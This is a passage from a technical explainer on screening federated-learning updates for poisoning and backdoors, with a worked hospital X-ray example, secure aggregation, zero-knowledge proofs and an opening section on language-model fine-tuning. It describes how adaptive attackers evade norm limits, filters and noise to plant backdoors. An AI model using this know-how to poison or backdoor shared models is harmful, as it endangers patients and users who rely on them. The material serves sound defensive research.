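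Testing the models on random inputs requires no X-rays or labels. Suppose nineteen hospitals' models give "healthy" an average probability of about 60% on these inputs, and the twentieth hospital's model gives it 85%. The twentieth hospital may have trained its model on many images falsely labelled healthy, or on images from a screening programme in which most people really are healthy. The responses are a clue to a client's training data, but they are not enough to tell whether the labels were right. Random inputs are also very unlikely to contain the trigger.

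*Your Neighbors Know* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors when clients train without a central server, cites later methods that inspect other evidence, including the alignment of updates, differences between parameters, and the inferred distribution of each client's data.

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) inspects submitted models for signs of training on swapped labels. Clients run each model on a public dataset and record its gradients, which are the changes that further training would make. They summarise the gradients in 45 numbers, such as averages and ranges. A "judge model", trained on the same measures from clean training, then marks the submission as normal or unusual. There is no central server, so every client trains a judge and the clients vote on which one to use.

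The vote has a weakness because each client tests the judges only on clean data, and a judge passes if it classifies the data as normal. A judge that classified everything as normal would get a perfect score but never catch an attack. The clients should also test each judge on models with known faults.

### What a validation set cannot reveal

Suppose the hospitals' server has 5,000 X-rays, the classifier gets 90% of them right, and a certain rare condition appears in 0.1% of them, or five images. If an update makes the model fail on all five, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The sampling error of the accuracy is

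√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) = 0.0042

or about 0.4 points. The total failure is a quarter of that. For a fall of 0.1 points to equal two sampling errors, the server would need about 360,000 X-rays.

Comparing the old and new models on the same images is more sensitive, because only the images whose answers changed affect the result. But an ordinary round of training changes many answers. If 50 images went from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong, the difference would vary randomly by around ten images, and five failures could easily go unnoticed.

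A small reference dataset may not contain the condition. A random sample of 100 X-rays has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. The best remedy is to collect cases of the condition deliberately and score them separately. With 200 such X-rays, a total failure would be obvious, but this method works only for conditions that someone has thought of.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. A well-made backdoor changes none of the model's answers on a validation set that lacks the trigger. A set of 360,000 X-rays would be no better than one of 5,000 if none of them contained the trigger. The voters in BaFFLe caught backdoors through side effects, so they would miss one that had no side effects on their images.

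A good validation result is therefore evidence that the model still works on the kinds of cases in the validation set. It shouldn't override a warning from another check, such as one that flags an update with a very large norm.

### Where reference data comes from and how it ages

Cao and colleagues suggest that an operator could have its own staff produce the data, for example by having Google employees type on the Gboard keyboard, or could pay people to label digits. A hundred examples of either would be cheap. X-rays, however, need radiologists to label them, and a hundred images could hardly cover every disease, age group and type of scanner in twenty hospitals.

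Public image collections are an alternative. The five that Lotfinia and colleagues used include one of images from children, which would fill the most obvious gap. But the images may have been labeled using different criteria for pneumonia, and attackers can download them too and check in advance whether an update will pass. Cao and colleagues warn that someone could poison data collected from the internet or an insider could corrupt the reference set. FLTrust assumes clean reference data and may fail without it.

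Somebody therefore has to vouch for the labels, even when there is no central server. In FIDELIS, the party that requests the training supplies the public dataset, so the clients have to trust that party instead. The twenty hospitals could have two radiologists from different hospitals label each image independently, and record who labeled it and when. They should also limit how many images any one hospital contributes, because a hospital that supplied most of the set would largely determine how the server evaluates the others' updates.

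The operator should keep a separate set of data for the final test. FedVal chooses one of its settings each round by testing the options on the validation set, and the server-learning method trains on the server's data directly. After hundreds of rounds, the model may do better on the images used in these ways than on new ones.

Even a good reference dataset becomes outdated as hospitals buy new scanners, patients change and doctors revise their definitions. Suppose all twenty hospitals start with a cosine of 0.6 under FLTrust. Ten of them then replace their scanners, and their cosines fall to 0.3 because the server still has only old images. Their combined share of the weight drops from a half to a third, although their updates are honest and the model will be used on images like theirs in future.

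The server can't safely keep the reference dataset current by adding images that the shared model has labelled, because a harmful update could then influence the standard used to judge later updates. People need to label the new images. When several hospitals' scores fall soon after a known change in equipment or diagnosis, the operator should check the reference dataset before blaming the hospitals.

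## Why filters exclude honest clients and miss harmful ones

Better scores and fresher reference data would prevent some of a filter's mistakes. Others would remain, either because the updates lack the information needed to avoid them or because people disagree about which mistakes are worse.

### The same update can be honest or hostile

Suppose six hospitals send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a children's hospital sends 3.0. The average of all seven values is 1.29 and the median is 1.0.

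If the children's hospital is honest, the server should average all seven updates and use 1.29, but if an intruder controls that hospital's computer, the server should average the other six and use 1.0.

| Value the server uses | Error if 3.0 is honest | Error if 3.0 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 (average) | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.14 (halfway) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.00 (median) | 0.29 | 0 |

The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same result, which will be wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them. More rounds don't help, because an honest children's hospital and a patient attacker could both keep sending 3.0.

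The unavoidable error grows with the difference between clients. If the children's hospital sent 5.0 instead, the two correct answers would be 1.0 and 1.57, and no rule could guarantee an error below 0.29.

### Lower bounds on the error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version of this argument. For any training method, there are federations in which the squared gradient of the final model is at least of the order of

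(f/m) · ζ²

Here f of the m clients are bad, and ζ² is the average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which is zero at the best model, so the bound means no method can guarantee reaching that model. The bound doubles when the share of bad clients doubles, quadruples when the typical difference between honest clients' gradients doubles, and doesn't fall with longer training.

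Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a more realistic measure of how much honest clients differ. They assume that

average squared difference ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

where g is the average honest gradient. G covers differences that remain even at the best shared model, and B covers differences that are larger while the model is still poor. They prove that no method can guarantee a useful result unless the share of bad clients is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the guaranteed error in the loss cannot be smaller than

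(1/8μ) · f / (m − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ describes how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point.

The proof compares two cases that look the same to the server. In the first, f clients with unusual data are honest and f ordinary-looking clients are bad, and in the second, these roles are reversed. If the share of bad clients is too high, the right answers for the two cases can be arbitrarily far apart.

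The next table applies the middle factor of the formula to twenty hospitals.

| Bad hospitals | Factor if B² = 0 | Factor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no guarantee possible |
| 9 | 4.50 | no guarantee possible |

With one bad hospital, the extra differences hardly matter. With five, they decide whether any guarantee is possible at all.

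In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and up to nine bad clients joined them. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed once bad clients made up more than a quarter of the total, even with an extra step that mixes similar updates. In theory, these rules could tolerate almost half of the clients being bad if the honest clients' data did not differ.

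The proofs use a worst-case federation, and real ones may be much easier. Giving each client only one digit is also more extreme than any split likely among hospitals. To use the formula, an operator would need to estimate G and B, which requires knowing which clients are honest.

### What the main replies recover

In bucketing, the server puts clients into random groups of s, averages the updates in each group, and applies a rule such as the median to the group averages. This reduces the expected squared difference between the rule's honest inputs by a factor of s. However, one bad client can corrupt its group's average, so the share of bad inputs may rise by the same factor. For example, if one of twenty hospitals is bad and the server groups them in pairs, one of the ten averages can be bad.

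Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with twenty honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before. They then compared results when clients had similar data with results when clients held different digits.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
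| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The accuracies below 90% correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. Larger samples would have solved the problem in the earlier test, where each client used a single image, but they don't solve it here because a larger sample of one client's data still contains only that client's digits. Pairing recovered most of the loss for the median and the geometric median, and about 40% of it for Krum.

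Bucketing helps a single unusual client much less. In the example with seven hospitals, the server would form three pairs and leave one hospital unpaired. However it pairs them, the median of the four results is at most 1.13, still well below the honest average of 1.29.

*Fixing by Mixing* shows that bucketing also has no worst-case guarantee, because an unlucky draw can leave the groups as different as the clients were. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, including itself. This gave smaller errors than bucketing in the paper's experiments. But with one assumed attacker among the seven hospitals, it turns the six ordinary updates into 1.0 and the children's hospital's unusual update into 1.37. The median is still 1.0, so the children's hospital has no effect on the result, despite the method's very good guarantee.

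Momentum averages out random variation in each client's updates, but not lasting differences between clients, so the children's hospital would still send 3.0.

A large enough model may avoid the lower bound. If one set of parameters fits every honest client's data perfectly, honest gradients shrink to zero near the end of training, and a client that still sends large ones stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model if bad clients are few enough and honest clients differ little enough. They consider a perfect fit typical of modern networks, but it is impossible if two hospitals label the same X-ray differently. The proof also covers only the loss on the training data, not accuracy on new patients.

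Clustering treats a group of similar outliers as a probable minority and excludes only isolated clients. Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) tested three versions in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*. One groups clients by characteristics the clients publish, such as sex or ethnicity, and looks for outliers within each group. The other two group the updates themselves.

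They report more accurate models than existing filters produce on three datasets, but only for attacks that change labels, and with a single malicious client. The minority clients may also have been unrealistically alike. In one test, 19 clients each held 1,500 records of Black people, or 28,500 in total. The original dataset contained 4,228 such records, so the clients must have shared records or used artificial ones.

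Among the twenty hospitals, clustering would help if three treated children, but it can't find a group when only one does. Two attackers who send similar updates could also pass as a minority. Publishing personal characteristics also gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

One shared model may not suit every client, so some methods train personalised models as well. In Ditto, a 2021 method that Khandpur Singh and colleagues mention, each client also trains its own model and keeps it close to the shared one. The children's hospital could then have an accurate model even if the server excluded its updates. But the other nineteen hospitals, which also treat some children, would still use a shared model that had learned little about children.

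### Rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose the server receives 10,000 updates, ten of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful updates and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful updates and about 200 honest ones, so only about 4.5% of the flagged updates are harmful.

Figures for a real filter give a similar result. *FLTracer* (2023) reports catching 96.88% of attackers on average and wrongly flagging 2.67% of honest clients. At these rates, about 3.5% of the flags among the same 10,000 updates would be correct. A filter that catches 95% of harmful updates would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest updates for half of its flags to be correct.

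The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful updates are. Twenty hospitals send 10,000 updates over 500 rounds. If one hospital sends a harmful update every round, 500 updates are harmful and about 71% of the first filter's flags are correct. If all twenty hospitals are honest, the filter still raises 200 flags, all wrong. The operator doesn't know in advance which case applies.

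Requiring two tests to agree can make flags much more reliable. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, they agree on flagging about nine harmful updates and four honest ones, so 69% of the joint flags are right. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An update from the children's hospital may have an unusual direction, an unusual length and a high loss on adult X-rays, all because the hospital's patients are children.

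FLTracer compares each client's behaviour with its own earlier rounds as well as with other clients, so a client that is always unusual in the same way is less likely to raise an alarm. A new scanner could still trigger one. Like other methods that use history, FLTracer also needs clients that take part in more than one round.

For phones, false alarms may not matter much. If a filter rejects 200 honest updates out of 9,990, the model loses about 2% of its data, and nobody has to investigate the rejections. This loss is acceptable if the excluded phones are a fair sample of all phones.

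### The same clients lose out repeatedly

A filter can have a low average rate of false exclusion and still exclude one honest client much of the time. Suppose all twenty hospitals are honest and the filter excludes 2% of their 10,000 updates over 500 rounds. Each hospital misses ten rounds if the 200 exclusions are spread evenly, but if they all fall on the children's hospital, it misses 200 rounds, or 40% of the training. Even a filter that excluded the children's hospital in every round, and no other hospital, would have a false-exclusion rate of only 5%.

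Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) write that when clients' data differ, filters often flag honest outliers while carefully designed harmful updates pass. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods could remove honest clients with rare data, particularly those from minority groups. *RAB²-DEF* (2024), which describes a defence designed to avoid such removals, calls clients with skewed data "poor clients" and describes their exclusion as unfair.

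A filter's effect on the people behind the data is harder to measure, because a model can perform poorly for a minority even without a filter. Khandpur Singh and colleagues trained a model on pooled income data, without federated learning or an attack. It misclassified 12.0% of high-earning Black people as low earners, compared with 8.8% of other high earners. Researchers therefore have to compare such gaps with and without a filter to measure how much harm it does.

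Valadi and colleagues provide some evidence that the method of combining updates matters. On US census data, FedVal raised recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) for under-represented groups from 19% to 50%.

Their test with two missing classes of photograph is less clear evidence against filters, because plain averaging, which excludes no clients, also failed on those classes. Loss function-based rejection, which is a filter, did somewhat better. Valadi and colleagues suggest that it removed some of the clients that lacked the two classes and so favoured those with complete data. A filter can therefore help a minority of clients if the server's reference dataset represents their data.

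Excluding many honest clients can also strengthen an attack, as happened with FoolsGold on photographs. In another test by Valadi and colleagues, 10% of the clients in each round were malicious, and Multi-Krum removed half of all clients. Combined with clipping and noise, it produced a worse model than plain averaging did, probably because the malicious updates got through. If a round has 30 clients, three of them malicious, and the filter removes 15 honest ones, the attackers' share doubles from 10% to 20%.

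Khandpur Singh and colleagues offer the useful standard that a filter should be equally likely to exclude honest clients from minority and majority groups. When there is only one children's hospital, the operator can apply this standard by recording how often the filter excludes each hospital instead of relying on the average exclusion rate.

### Attackers can respond to the rule

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), finds that most defences against backdoors suit known attacks, and that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a whole model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing the model's answers will reveal. A single client controls only part of the training, so that proof does not apply directly to federated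 learning.

An attacker may also target something the filter doesn't measure. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that leave overall accuracy almost unchanged but make the model less fair to one group. In the hospital federation, the classifier might miss more pneumonia in children while its total number of mistakes stayed the same. Distance-based rules would give no grounds for flagging such an update. The paper's own defence weights updates by a fairness score, so somebody first has to choose the groups and the measure of fairness.

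A bad client can send an update identical to an honest client's. No filter can tell the two apart, but repeated copies give the honest client's data too much influence. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 clients that held different data, five of them bad. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, which has no defence against bad clients. It was lower with three defences, at 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the median and 37.3% for Krum.

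The best response is to limit every client's influence without trying to identify attackers. Centred clipping, which does this, kept accuracy at 91.5% in the same test. Each client still has some influence, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### A threshold is a choice between two harms

A filter that scores updates still needs a threshold. Mai and colleagues write that when a filter compares an update's direction with the server's own, a strict threshold reduces the contribution of honest clients, possibly to nothing, while a loose one is likely to admit harmful updates. They recommend combining a loose threshold with other defences.

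Suppose a strict setting catches 95% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, while a loose setting catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.2%. The table shows the average results for 10,000 updates, ten of them harmful.

| Setting | Harmful updates accepted | Honest updates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 200 |
| Loose | 3 | 20 |

The strict setting blocks 2.5 more harmful updates but also excludes 180 more honest ones. It is the better choice only if accepting one harmful update is worse than excluding 72 honest ones.

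Experiments can estimate the numbers in the table, but they can't determine how many false exclusions are acceptable to prevent one attack. Losing 72 updates may be trivial for a phone keyboard. In the hospital example, the lost updates may all come from the children's hospital, while the harmful update may make the model miss pneumonia in adults, so choosing a setting means deciding how much risk each group of patients should bear.

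Removing a fixed number of clients per round involves the same choice. Valadi and colleagues point out that the number must exceed the average number of attackers, because some rounds will contain more. In one of their setups, the server draws ten of 40 clients in each of 60 rounds. If four of the 40 are malicious, an average round contains one of them. Over the 60 rounds, however, there is a 92% chance that at least one round contains three or more, and a 13% chance that at least one contains all four. A filter that removed four clients every time could remove every attacker in any round, but would exclude at least three honest clients per round on average.

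Lowering a client's weight instead of excluding it still requires somebody to decide how quickly the weight falls, and a very low weight is almost the same as exclusion. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that other settings also affect who is left out. For example, a deadline for sending updates favours clients with fast computers.

The hospitals can make the choice openly before training begins. They could agree on the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group of patients and on how many rounds the filter may exclude a hospital before someone contacts it. Staff at the children's hospital should take part, since the model's overall accuracy would barely show the harm to their patients.

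### Which limits better methods could remove

Better formulas for combining updates can't remove the ambiguity of the 3.0. Allouah and colleagues show that existing rules, combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, already achieve an error within a constant factor of the paper's lower bound. New rules could still reduce that factor or tolerate more bad clients.

The bounds assume that the server has only the updates, so other evidence could help it do better. If it also had trustworthy labelled X-rays of children, it could test whether the 3.0 update helps to diagnose children. Similar updates from a second children's hospital would be weaker evidence, since both hospitals could be using the same faulty software. Neither kind of evidence would rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images.

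The number of false alarms is a practical limit. Better tests could reduce it, and so could removing avoidable differences between clients, such as unequal numbers of training steps. The operator can also avoid many false exclusions of unusual clients by collecting reference data for those clients' patients and checking the results for each group.

With much better data and more accurate tests, a filter would exclude fewer honest clients and miss fewer harmful ones. But as long as it makes any mistakes, someone still has to choose a threshold by deciding which kind of mistake to tolerate more.

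## Checking updates that privacy protection hides

Most of the checks described so far require access to each client's individual update, but many federations hide these updates from the server because they can reveal the data used to compute them.

For example, suppose a very small model multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. When a client trains it for one step on one image, each weight changes in proportion to the model's error times that pixel, and the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. If two weights change by 0.6 and 1.5 and the constant changes by 0.3, anyone who sees the update can divide the weight changes by 0.3 to recover the pixel values, 2 and 5.

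A hospital's update mixes thousands of images over many steps, so reconstructing data from it is much harder. But *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that reconstructed sensitive data from the updates of real neural networks.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

With secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the values are summed. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and −1. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share −4, and B and C share 7.

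| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 − 4 | 9 |
| B | 5 | −10 + 7 | 2 |
| C | −1 | +4 − 7 | −4 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The server gets the correct sum without learning any of the three values. If C drops out before sending anything, the server has 9 + 2 = 11, but A and B's values add up to 8. A and B then help the server reconstruct C's masks, −4 and 7, which it subtracts to get 8. The protocol cannot hide a value from everyone else acting together, since A and B can always subtract their own values from the full sum to find C's.

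Now suppose C holds 1,000 instead of −1. It sends 997, and the sum is 1,008. The server may notice that the sum is far too large. In this small example, it could also tell that C caused this, because 997 stands out. In a real system it couldn't, because clients draw the masks from a very large range and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so every value sent looks random.

Subtler errors may go unnoticed. If C held 20, the sum would be 28, which might look normal. C could also keep its true value and subtract 6 instead of 7, which would make the sum 8. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guarantees that the inputs stay private, but not that the sum is correct.

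The server can still check the combined model, for example by asking clients to vote on it, as in BaFFLe. To check individual updates, it needs cryptography, special hardware or a different way of grouping clients.

### Proving that an update is within a limit

Norm clipping needs only the length of each update, and a client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing the update. In RoFL, each client sends a commitment, which fixes the values in its update but keeps them hidden, and a zero-knowledge proof that those values are within the limit. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. The server also uses the commitments to check that the masks cancel.

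The server sets the limit by asking clients for the lengths of their updates and multiplying the median by 1.5. Clients may lie about their lengths, but the median stays reliable as long as most of them are honest. The seven lengths used earlier ranged from 4.0 to 9.0 with a median of 4.5, so the limit would be 6.75. The hospital with the longest update would shorten it to 6.75 before sending it, and would still take part in the round.

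RoFL keeps updates private even if the server is dishonest and cooperates with some clients. However, it guarantees a correct sum only if the server follows the protocol.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any check that examines one update at a time against public settings, including checks on its length, its direction and its distance from a reference update. Each client splits its update into shares and gives one to every other client. To share the value 5, for instance, a client could choose the line 5 + 2x and give out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two shares reveal the line and therefore the 5, but one share alone reveals nothing about the value. If another client shares the value 3 in the same way, each recipient can add its two shares, and the sums lie on a line that equals 8 at x = 0.

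The clients use their shares to check one another's proofs under the server's supervision. Extra shares let the server correct false answers if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With twenty hospitals, EIFFeL tolerates up to five malicious ones.

The table gives the costs for 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The researchers compressed each update first to reduce these costs.

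| Task | Parameters | Numbers left after compression | Time per round | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

Compression lowered accuracy on the photographs by about 7%, but twenty hospitals could probably do without compression. By the paper's formula, the amount of data each client transfers grows with the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the size of the update. For twenty hospitals, one of them malicious, and an uncompressed update of a million parameters, the formula gives roughly 260 MB per hospital per round.

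EIFFeL can't run rules that compare clients with one another, such as Multi-Krum. An older system called BREA can, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates, and with 250 clients it took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL.

Some of these checks also need reference data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set their limits using 10,000 public examples from the same collections as the clients' data. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) describes a proof that a client's model is close, in direction and distance, to one the server trained on clean data. If the server's clean X-rays all show adults, an honest children's hospital might not be able to produce a valid proof.

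### A valid update can still carry a backdoor

A proof that an update is within a limit doesn't show that the client's data or intentions were good. Lycklama and colleagues tested what an attacker could do within a norm limit. They ran tests on handwritten digits, where 30 of 3,383 clients took part in each round, and on photographs, where 40 of 100 did.

Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round. The limit stopped this, and it also stopped a client that attacked in every round if the target was a common kind of image, such as an ordinary 7 that the attacker wanted the model to read as a 1. The attack success rate stayed below 10% throughout training.

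Results differed for rare images, because few honest clients had them and so honest training did little to undo the backdoor. A client attacking every round reached a success rate of 50% after 75 rounds when the target was a 7 written in the European style. Reaching the same rate took 500 rounds when the target was photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks. Attackers who only mislabelled their data and otherwise followed the protocol could plant these backdoors too, and a proof of validity would not have flagged their updates.

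Lycklama and colleagues consider this a smaller worry for phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected consistently, which in a large federation means hundreds of thousands of devices. But in the federation of twenty hospitals, a single malicious hospital already has the access this attack needs.

### Testing hidden updates on hidden data

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, use it to test each hidden update on other clients' private data. Clients split their updates and some of their training examples into shares and send these to a small group of computing parties, which then take the following steps without seeing the underlying values:

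1. They measure the length of each update and compare it with a limit based on the median.
2. For each client, they pick other clients at random to supply test data. If f clients may be malicious, they pick 2f + 1.
3. They measure how much the client's update raises or lowers accuracy on each of these test sets, drop the extreme results and average the rest.
4. They keep the best-scoring updates, discarding as many as there may be malicious clients, and add up those that also passed the length check.

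The server receives only the combined result. The updates stay private as long as more than half of the computing parties are honest. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider independent servers unrealistic for a company that trains on its own users' phones. Hospitals might find them easier to arrange, for example by choosing a university, a health ministry and one of their own members to run them.

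Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with simpler checks, using 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The adaptive attackers knew which check they faced, and the researchers let them report any test score they liked when SLVR used their data. The table shows the model's accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Check | Photographs, swapped labels | Photographs, adaptive | House numbers, adaptive | Clothing, adaptive |
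|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, limit based on the median | 79.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 70.9% |
| Distance from a public reference | 79.8% | 29.1% | 30.8% | 79.8% |
| Direction | 78.1% | 22.1% | 43.1% | 71.4% |
| SLVR | 78.1% | 73.3% | 83.6% | 83.0% |

All four checks handled swapped labels about equally well, so a test with only simple attacks would have made SLVR look unnecessary. The results for the length check show that updates within the length limit can ruin a model's overall accuracy, even without a backdoor. All of these attacks targeted overall accuracy, so the results don't show how well SLVR handles backdoors.

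SLVR also adapted when clients with pictures of house numbers joined a federation that had been training on handwritten digits. The simpler length and distance checks rejected the newcomers because their updates were so long. But Choi and colleagues turned off SLVR's own length check for this test, so the complete system might have rejected the newcomers too.

The check takes a lot of time and data. With 20 clients and a larger image network, the accuracy test took about 7 minutes on a fast local network and 58 minutes on a slower, long-distance one. The complete check involved almost 12 GB of data. At an hour per round, 500 rounds would take about three weeks. The researchers simulated all the parties on one laptop, so better equipment could be faster. But they also assumed that every computing party followed the protocol, and they used only ten test examples per client, so measured accuracy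 could change only in steps of ten percentage points.

Like DnC, SLVR removes a set number of updates in every round, even when all clients are honest. If the twenty hospitals allow for one bad member, SLVR would test the children's hospital's updates on images from three randomly chosen hospitals. Most or all of those hospitals would treat mainly adults, so the children's hospital could easily have the lowest score every round.

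### Proving that the server ran the filter

Clients may also distrust the server, which could leave out an honest hospital or claim to have run a filter that it skipped. CustodianFL provides a proof that the server ran its filter correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) presents a proof that outsiders can check too.

Each client posts a commitment to its update on a public board that nobody can alter. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches the average, removes updates that score below a public threshold, and averages the rest. It publishes proofs that it carried out these steps correctly, starting from the full set of updates on the board. An auditor can check the proofs without seeing any updates.

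The server in this system sees every update, so the system doesn't resolve the conflict between privacy and filtering. It protects clients from a server that cheats in its calculations, but not from one that tries to reconstruct their data.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a simple filter because sorting and repeated comparisons are hard to prove efficiently. Across three datasets and six attacks on overall accuracy, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, accuracy with this filter averaged 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points with the median and 1.8 with the researchers' own earlier filter, which is too complex to prove efficiently, so making the filter provable lowered accuracy by about one point.

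In small tests with a prototype, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For 100 clients and a million parameters, the researchers estimate 147 seconds to produce a proof and 86 seconds to check it. This may be optimistic, because they estimate 108 seconds for only 100,000 parameters and found that the time for the most demanding proofs grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

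### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Clients can encrypt their updates so that only a program inside this area can decrypt them. Because the program works on the decrypted updates, it can run any filter, including ones that compare clients, without lengthy proofs. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, a robust aggregation system that works this way.

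Clients need to know which program the server is running before they send it anything. Phones can already check this in the Google design that Eichner and colleagues describe. An operator could include a filter in the server's software, and clients could then confirm that the server was running the agreed version.

This approach replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip's manufacturer. If someone finds a way to read the protected memory, every update in it is exposed. The hardware also doesn't make the filter more accurate, so a filter that excludes the children's hospital on an ordinary server would exclude it here too.

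### Sums over small groups

The server can also run secure aggregation separately in several small groups. With twenty hospitals in four groups of five, it would get four sums. It could compare their lengths and directions, test each on labelled X-rays, or take their median. This takes less work than computing one large sum, because each hospital would share masks with four others instead of nineteen.

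Hospitals give up some privacy in return. Four members of a group could work out the fifth member's update by pooling their own, while in a single group of twenty this would take nineteen. Averaging can also hide an unusual update. If four hospitals send 1.0 for a parameter and the children's hospital sends 3.0, their average is 1.4, which may not look unusual. If the server rejects the group, it also loses the other four hospitals' updates.

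Forming new random groups each round would help the server find a hospital that always sends harmful updates. Any other hospital has a 4 in 19 chance of being in the same group as that hospital in a given round. After three rounds, an average of about 0.2 of the nineteen others would have been in the suspicious group every time. But the server could single out an honest hospital with unusual patients in the same way, which the privacy protection was partly meant to prevent.

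### Noise as a limit and as a cover

Even if the server sees only sums of client updates, the shared model can reveal something about the training data. Differential privacy limits this by clipping each client's update and adding random noise. It guarantees that any outcome of training is at most e^ε times as likely with a given client's data as without it, plus a small added probability. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

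The same guarantee limits a bad client's influence. Suppose ε is 1 and, without a certain hospital, there is a 1% chance that the final model will miss most cases of pneumonia. With that hospital, the chance is at most about 2.7%, plus the allowance, whatever data it used. For five hospitals acting together, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless. The guarantee also depends on clipping, which a malicious client can skip unless the server can enforce the limit on update size, for example by requiring a proof.

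Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors on rare images because it makes the model less able to memorise those images. The noise may also make the model worse at recognising rare conditions that honest hospitals want it to learn.

Noise can hide small manipulations too. Suppose each of the twenty hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a parameter, and one also shifts the parameter by 0.05 every round. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces this to about 0.045, which is still almost as large as the shift.

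### What hidden updates mean for human reviewers

With ordinary secure aggregation, reviewers who see a suspicious sum cannot tell which hospital's update caused it, so they would have to ask all twenty what had changed.

RoFL and EIFFeL identify the clients whose proofs fail. EIFFeL publishes a list of them, and a client that the server has listed wrongly can prove the mistake from the public records of the check. The other clients then stop the round. Reviewers learn that an update failed but not how far it was from passing. An honest hospital can run the same public check on its own update before sending it, to see whether it passes.

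In SLVR, the results of the checks stay hidden from everyone, including the hospital whose update was checked. If SLVR excluded the children's hospital 500 times in a row, the only sign might be a model that worked poorly for children. The hospitals could ask for a modified version that reveals, say every 100 rounds, how often it has excluded each member.

Lesaignoux and colleagues also hide exclusions from clients and auditors, partly because attackers could use them to learn how close they can get to the threshold. The server's operator still knows which hospital to contact, but an excluded hospital can't find out on its own that it was excluded, so it can't object unless someone tells it.

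With commitments, reviewers can examine one update without seeing the others. The hospitals could agree in advance that a member whose update fails a check will show that update to two named reviewers. The reviewers could compare it with the commitment to confirm that the hospital hadn't replaced it, then test it on labelled X-rays from patients like the hospital's own.

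## Screening contributions to language models

An update can make a language model better at its intended task and still teach it to help with dangerous requests. Most of the checks described so far compare updates with one another or count mistakes on labelled examples, so they can easily miss this kind of harm.

### Fine-tuning with adapters

Suppose the twenty hospitals want an assistant that answers questions from their staff. They take an existing language model and train it further on their own examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Researchers call this federated instruction tuning.

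Training and sending a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing and bandwidth, so the hospitals would probably use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). With LoRA, a client leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W + BA

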